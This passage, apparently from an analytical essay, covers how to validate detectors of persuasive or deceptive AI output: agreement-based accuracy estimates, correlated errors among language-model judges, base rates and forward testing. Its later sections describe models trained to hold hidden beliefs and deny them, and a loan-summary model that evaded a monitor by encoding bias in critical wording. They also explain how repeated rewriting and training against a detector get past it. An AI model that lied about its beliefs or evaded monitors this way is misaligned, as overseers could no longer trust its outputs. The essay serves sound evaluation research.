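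Two persuasion detectors might agree because both give high scores to long messages. The tester can check this by comparing the detectors' scores on messages of the same length, but this approach works only for explanations the tester thinks of.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Agreement can give more than a general impression. Suppose three detectors each flag or don't flag the same outputs, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *a₁* and *a₂*,

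*agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)*.

This rearranges to

*2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)*.

The quantity 2*a* − 1 is a detector's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect detector. If the first and second detectors agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 71%, and the second and third on 78%, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56. Multiplying the two products that involve the first detector and dividing by the third product leaves the square of the first detector's edge:

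*edge of the first detector = √(0.48 × 0.42 ÷ 0.56) = 0.6*.

An edge of 0.6 means an accuracy of 80%. The same calculation gives 90% for the second detector and 85% for the third. None of the three estimates requires labelled outputs. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive this result for any three classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use the same approach in *Fast and Three-rious* to combine unreliable sources of labels into training data.

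The calculation assumes that the detectors are better than chance. Accuracies of 20%, 10% and 15% would produce the same agreement rates, because detectors that are usually wrong also agree with one another. Ruling this out is safe on ordinary output but less safe above the rater ceiling, where detectors trained on human ratings might all have learned to treat unfamiliar correct answers as mistakes.

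The example also assumes that each detector is equally accurate on outputs that should be flagged and on outputs that shouldn't. Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which estimates sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe how it usually works:

1. Guess the correct label for each output, for example by majority vote.
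2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each detector's error rates.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the detectors that now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure can settle on a poor solution if the initial guesses are bad. Researchers have also applied it to language models that judge other models' output. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the standard version still assumes that, among outputs with the same true label, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

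### When detectors share errors

Now suppose that the first two detectors learned from the same data and make many of the same mistakes. They are still 80% and 90% accurate, but they are wrong together on 7.5% of outputs instead of the 2% that independent errors would produce. They therefore agree on 85% of outputs instead of 74%. If nothing else changes, the method reports the following:

| Detector | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
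|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Second | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Third | 85% | 85% | 79% |

The third detector drops from second place to last because it doesn't share the others' mistakes. No one could detect this from the three agreement rates, because detectors with independent errors and accuracies of 86%, 98% and 79% would have produced the same rates.

Platanios and colleagues also propose a method for detectors whose errors may be related. Infinitely many combinations of accuracies and shared errors can fit the same agreement rates, so they choose the one with the least dependence between errors. On two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. In this example, though, the method would give incorrect accuracies of 86%, 98% and 79%, because they fit the agreement rates without any dependence between errors.

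A fourth detector can reveal shared errors. If all the errors are independent, the product of edges for the first and second detectors times the product for the third and fourth must equal the product for the first and third times the product for the second and fourth. With a fourth detector that is 75% accurate, both results are 0.168. If the first two detectors share errors, the first result rises to 0.245. The tester can then tell that some detectors share errors, but not whether they are the first and second or the third and fourth.

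Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare tests for a disease that has no definitive test. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the analyst needs to know which tests are related, ideally from how they work. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood will often make the same mistakes. Even unrelated tests may all miss mild cases. Similarly, unrelated detectors may all recognise blatant manipulation and all miss subtle manipulation.

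It is even harder to notice when every detector measures the wrong thing. Parisi and colleagues consider a "cartel" of classifiers that predict something other than the truth. If only some classifiers belong to the cartel, the pattern of agreement can reveal it. But if all the detectors respond to length, their agreement looks just like that of detectors that work, and the calculation measures how accurately they recognise long messages.

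Shared errors matter more when the target is rare. Parisi and colleagues use covariance to measure how much two classifiers' verdicts agree beyond chance. If two detectors each have a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 15%, and verdicts are coded as 1 and −1, their covariance is 0.49 when half the outputs should be flagged but only 0.038 when 2% should. In the 2% case, if both detectors wrongly flag the same output more often than chance would produce, by one in every hundred ordinary outputs, the covariance rises by 0.039, which is about as much as the detectors' accuracy contributes.

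The method may still be better than the usual alternative of treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* describes simulations in which that alternative distorted the accuracy estimates much more than wrongly assuming independence did. A tester who has only fallible ratings could therefore include the raters as one more detector with unknown accuracy, instead of using their labels as the reference standard.

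### Language models make the same mistakes

Several kinds of detector rely on language models, so it matters how often different models are wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

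*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

Researchers can express the overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

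*effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could raise this to at most 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

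Kohli used the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the reference standard. That seems reasonable for everyday sentences, although the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as shared errors. If the outputs had been beyond human judgement, the same data could not have been used to distinguish the models' shared mistakes from correct answers that the annotators missed.

Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main set of examples, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If three judges are each 92% accurate and their errors have that correlation, the agreement calculation estimates their accuracy at about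 97%, which understates their error rate by more than half.

Weaker models can help here because they make different mistakes from leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models are therefore more useful for judging how far to trust the leading models than for outvoting them.

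Shared errors also distort a detector's scores for models better than itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, and found that this overrated models less accurate than the marker and underrated more accurate ones. When the marker had got a question wrong, it marked right answers to that question as wrong. A panel whose members all get the same questions wrong will also mark right answers to them as wrong, and the members' agreement may make the underrating look well supported.

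Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. A tester could get these from tasks with hidden answers, and then correct the agreement rates on tasks without answers. In the example with three detectors, the first two are wrong together 5.5 percentage points more often than independent errors would allow. Subtracting four times this excess from their inflated product of edges gives

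*0.70 − 4 × 0.055 = 0.48*,

which restores the correct estimates of 80%, 90% and 85%. But the correction works only if the detectors share errors as often on railway policy as they do on the trusted examples, which the tester can't check without knowing the answers about railway policy.

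## From a test result to an error rate in use

A test measures a detector's errors on outputs that a tester chose. In use, the detector scores a different mix of outputs, from models that keep changing, so even a detector with an excellent test result can be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

### When the target is rare

Suppose an assistant writes a million outputs, of which 100 exceed what raters can judge. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900. Its precision is

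*90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%*.

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to find the 90 genuine cases.

A flag still multiplies the odds that an output qualifies by 90% ÷ 1%, or 90, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. That is enough to justify a second, slower check, but hardly enough to justify withholding a message from the minister who asked for it. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent errors, the two would both flag 81 genuine cases and about 100 false ones per million outputs, for a precision of 45%, which would be lower if the detectors shared errors.

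For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the detector could raise only 90 false flags in the million, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Raising the threshold might achieve this, but would reduce sensitivity somewhat.

### How much testing a low error rate takes

It takes a lot of data to show that a false-positive rate is that low. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false flag in *n* independent ordinary outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, which requires about

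*n = 3 ÷ p*.

A test needs about 33,000 ordinary outputs with no false flags to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector's false-flag rate is at most 0.009%. If there is one false flag, the test needs about 53,000.

The tester doesn't have to label all 33,000 outputs, since one that the detector passes can't be a false flag. If the target is rare, she can draw a random sample of live outputs and check only the ones the detector flags. But the outputs have to be independent. If they are replies to just 300 prompts, 110 for each, and the detector's errors on replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05, they give only as much information as about 5,100 independent outputs. Finding no false flags would then show only that the rate is below about 0.06%.

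By the same formula, a detector that misses none of 300 qualifying outputs has a miss rate below about 1%. If one output in 10,000 qualifies, finding 300 in a random sample would take about three million outputs, and the tester would have to search the ones the detector did not flag. In practice, she has to collect or create strong outputs separately, and they may differ from the ones that occur in use.

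Even a very good test result can leave a detector's precision very uncertain. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a test of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged one, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0005% to 0.11% for its false-positive rate. A detector of exceptional output with the same result and a sensitivity of 90% would raise between 5 and 1,100 false flags in the million outputs, so its precision could be anywhere from 8% to 95%.

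### How common the target might be

The figure of 100 in a million is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real base rate of output beyond human level. The closest measurement is of ordinary persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked at how often AI models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. The researchers took 40 popular Reddit posts that asked for information or advice on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and turned each into an opening question for five models. A language model played the user in 15 styles. Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. The researchers had first compared its judgements with those of two expert annotators on a small sample.

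At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common, the appeal to logic, appeared in 68.9% of AI replies and 22.6% of human ones. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of AI replies contained encouragement.

The base rate near 100% is for a very broad target, which counts an assistant as using persuasion if it gives a reason for its advice or tells a depressed student she isn't alone. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that using a persuasion technique doesn't make a message persuasive, and their simulated users had no real beliefs to change. A detector that flagged every reply would have almost perfect precision on this target, but it would be useless for finding output more persuasive than a person could write.

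That narrower target is presumably rare in everyday use, because most requests, such as for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, involve no opinion that the reply could change. It may be common elsewhere. On a platform that campaigns use for conversations like those Hackenburg and colleagues studied, perhaps half would qualify. The same detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, would perform very differently in the two places:

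| Share of outputs that qualify | True flags per million outputs | False flags per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

A developer might hope to work out the base rate from the detector's own flags, using

*base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*.

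This works when the target is common. In the first row, however, the detector flags 1.009% of outputs, and nearly all of those flags are false positives. If testing had only narrowed the false-positive rate to between 0.9% and 1.1%, the estimated base rate could be anywhere from zero to twelve times the true value.

The audit also suggests that a test built from instructed persuasion may not represent everyday replies. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, while the share of replies that prompted the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. A detector trained on these replies would have learned a somewhat different style from that of everyday replies.

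### From tested to untested strength

A test set contains only outputs whose strength someone could establish, whereas the detector's main purpose is to catch later outputs that are stronger. If those outputs have more of the features that made earlier ones strong, their scores will keep rising. But a new model might persuade people in a different way. For example, a detector that counts factual claims would give a low score to an output that changed people's minds with two well-chosen questions.

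A tester can't try the detector on models that don't exist yet, but she can put herself in the position of someone a generation ago:

1. Train the detector only on labelled outputs from older or weaker models.
2. Set the threshold on ordinary outputs from the same period, then change nothing.
3. Collect outputs from the next generation and label them by the same reference standard.
4. Compare the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate on the new outputs with its results on the old ones.
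5. Move one generation forward and repeat.

No such test seems to exist for detectors of exceptional persuasion or quality. Researchers have run several on authorship detectors, which are easier to test because the researchers know which texts an AI wrote. Nakajima and Mizuno ran the most thorough one. They took 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal and had them rewritten by 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained detectors on different sets of versions and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

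| Versions in the training data | Tested on | Share of AI rewrites the detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| The version under test | All 23 versions | Median 99.9% |
| The version under test and the company's earlier ones | All 23 versions | Median 99.3% |
| The company's earlier versions only | 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors | 85.5% or more |
| The company's earlier versions only | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
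| The company's earlier versions only | Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions | 0.6% or less |

The detectors worked on most releases but failed abruptly on two, rather than weakening gradually as models got newer. A tester who had checked only Meta's previous release, where the detector caught 99.2%, would have had no reason to expect it to catch only 3.8% on the next. Updating a detector can also create gaps in what it catches. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

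Covering every version at once also had drawbacks. Together, 23 specialised detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts when a flag from any one of them counted. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, even though its training data included examples from Muse-Glimmer.

The detectors failed on the two releases whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessor's. Across all pairs of versions, the correlation between the difference in vocabulary and the share caught was −0.85. A change in vocabulary could therefore serve as a warning, and a developer can measure it as soon as a new model is available, without labelling anything as strong or weak. It is less clear that this would work for a detector of persuasion, because a model can become more persuasive without changing the words it uses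 most.

Other studies also find that detectors perform unevenly on newer models. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), Pangram was nearly perfect on older models but flagged only 34% of the outputs of GPT 5.4. *M4* (2023) reported that a detector trained on ChatGPT's output from March 2023 still worked on its output from that September. In *LLMTrace* (2025), newer models weren't harder to detect either, apparently because the training data covered them better than it covered some older ones. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), text from the newest generation was somewhat harder to classify, but the generation of the model doing the detecting mattered more. Performance seems to depend on how closely a new model's output resembles the training data, and the model's release date is only a rough guide to that.

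A forward test must include ordinary outputs as well as targets. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on text from three models newer than the detectors' training data. One detector missed 23.25% of texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.43% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The other missed 3.42% and 18.40% respectively. The new test set contained no human text, so it could not measure false alarms. In a separate analysis of 10,000 older texts, the second detector flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 written by people, which makes its low miss rate on GPT-5.2 less impressive.

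A fall in sensitivity is harder to notice in use than a rise in false positives. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) followed detectors of AI-generated images from early 2023 to late 2025. One detector's sensitivity fell from about 75% to 39%, while false-positive rates across the detectors stayed fairly stable. Its users would have received no more false alarms than before, and so would have had no obvious sign that it was missing more AI-generated images.

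These results are a warning for detectors of strength, but an imperfect guide, because authorship detectors learn a style, and a company can change its models' style without making them any better. A detector that has learned to recognize sound arguments might last longer, but it could still fail because new models have knowledge that it lacks. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model could find invented facts in the output of others, but all did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that a larger model can state true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned.

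### Deception and the missing labels

For deception detectors, even the labels on today's outputs are in doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. In strategic deception, a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

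The deception may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what Alice believes.

The model may also be playing a role when it says something false. In one common test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, including "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When researchers asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model playing a role may not be trying to deceive anyone, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should react to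 its false statements.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get the model to admit to being Gemini. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen instead, the effect disappeared. A tester who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie in the first case might be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

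Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete. For example, a tester can take the label from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but a detector validated this way might catch only deception that the model spells out. They argue that nobody can currently show that detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic ones, though they don't claim that these detectors will fail.

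Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build better examples. They trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or habits, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The models used these in their reasoning but denied them when asked. To check that a belief was real, the researchers looked for its effects on tasks outside the training data. For instance, a model that believed the user was a woman would choose feminine endings for the user when translating into French.

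They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Detector | Lies that a prompt told the model to tell | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

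Another language model that read the reasoning did much better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select their examples. Smith and colleagues describe this problem with such labels.

Across 31 models of very different sizes, detectors of prompted lies did better on more capable models. This is encouraging, but it isn't a forward test, because the team trained new detectors for each model. The lies also didn't become more natural as the models became more capable. Other studies have tested probes on kinds of deception they weren't trained on, with mixed results. They report the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, which would be 50% for guessing. A probe in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reached 87%, 71% and 61% in three new settings. One in *The Truthfulness Spectrum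 Hypothesis* (2026), trained on an unusual kind of lie, fell to about 28% on ordinary truth and falsehood, which means it tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

A detector can perform badly because its threshold is wrong, even when its scores still help separate lies from honest answers. The probe that fell to a balanced accuracy of 0.52 still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the team had set its threshold on ordinary answers to general requests, which put it in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold for an earlier published probe. Correcting it cut the share of deceptive answers caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

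A detector of persuasion avoids most of these difficulties, because an experiment can measure a message's effect on readers without anyone knowing what the model believed. The difficulties still apply when the detector targets manipulation by deception or uses the model's internal activity to detect intent.

### Training against the detector

A new model may differ from an old one by accident. But if its developer trains it to avoid flags, it is likely to differ where the detector is weakest. The model can lower its score by no longer producing the target or by producing a version that the detector misses. The second may be easier if the target also helps to win approval.

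In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications, and a copy of the model used the summaries to decide on the applications. The researchers had biased the data so that the model received more reward for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language. The monitor then penalised the summaries less, but the bias continued. Training would favour such wording even without the model planning it or understanding why it worked.

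Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose that a campaigner has software rewrite a strong message until the detector passes it, and that each version has an independent 10% chance of passing. With ten versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*.

The detector's sensitivity is still 90% on any single version, but it stops this campaigner only about a third of the time.

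A detector held out of training can show whether a model has improved or has only learned to avoid the detector used in training. Suppose that two detectors each flag 5% of a model's outputs, and the developer trains against only one of them. If that detector's flag rate falls to 0.5% while the held-out detector still flags 4.5%, the model has probably learned little except how to avoid the first detector. If both rates fall to 0.5%, the training may have worked, unless the detectors share a blind spot. The held-out detector should therefore use a different method and different training data.

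The held-out detector will not stay independent forever. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one this detector flags least, the detector has influenced the model too, though much less than a reward would. The developer can slow this down by using the detector rarely and having a separate team run it and report only whether the model passed, but the team will eventually have to replace it.

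Repeated testing shows when a detector's measured error rate no longer holds in use. After every release, a tester could mix 300 outputs of known strength into the detector's normal workload. She would almost certainly notice a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, which would be about 3.5 standard errors. But reusing the same 300 outputs would only show that the detector still catches older models' tricks. Some outputs have to come from the newest model, and these are the expensive part of the test because labelling them takes new experiments or hidden answers.

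A detector's accuracy on ordinary new model releases doesn't show how quickly it would lose accuracy if models were trained against it. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models against the detectors, and they call this an important next step. Until a developer has measured the loss, it shouldn't assume that an error rate measured before such training still holds afterwards.

### What a validation report should state

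The entries below are for an invented detector that flags persuasive messages such as the one about high-speed rail.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Messages on public policy that raise British adults' support for a policy by at least 10 points on the day they read them |
| Reference standard | A randomised experiment with 400 readers for each message labelled as a target and for each flagged message, plus a shared control group |
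| Population | English replies from one named model version to requests for policy arguments, sampled in September 2026 |
| Threshold | A score of 0.93, chosen before the test |
| Error bounds | Caught 180 of 200 targets (95% interval 85–94%); wrongly flagged 4 of 20,000 ordinary messages (0.005–0.05%) |
| Expiry | The next release of the model or the detector, or any training on the score |

The tester should describe the reference standard in enough detail for a reader to see what could be wrong with it. If it consists of raters' labels, for instance, a detector that copies the raters will look better than a good detector. She should also say how she handled messages close to the 10-point line, since 400 readers can't reliably separate an effect of 9 points from one of 11. Leaving those messages out would make the detector look better than it will be in use.

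The report should include the threshold because if a tester tries many thresholds and reports only the best one, the result is partly due to luck. The bounds let readers calculate precision for their own base rate. If one message in 10,000 is a target and the sensitivity is 90%, this detector's precision is between about 15% and 62%. Anyone who runs it on millions of messages should also expect some flags by chance alone, as chess officials do when they screen thousands of honest players.

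Few published tests of detectors include an expiry date. Nakajima and Mizuno argue that the versions released since the last validation are a better guide than elapsed time to whether a result still holds, and that each update to a detector needs testing on old models as well as new ones. Results also depend on the detector's own version. On 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished, Pangram retired the version they had tested, so their figure of one false flag in 5,000 describes a product that has since been replaced.
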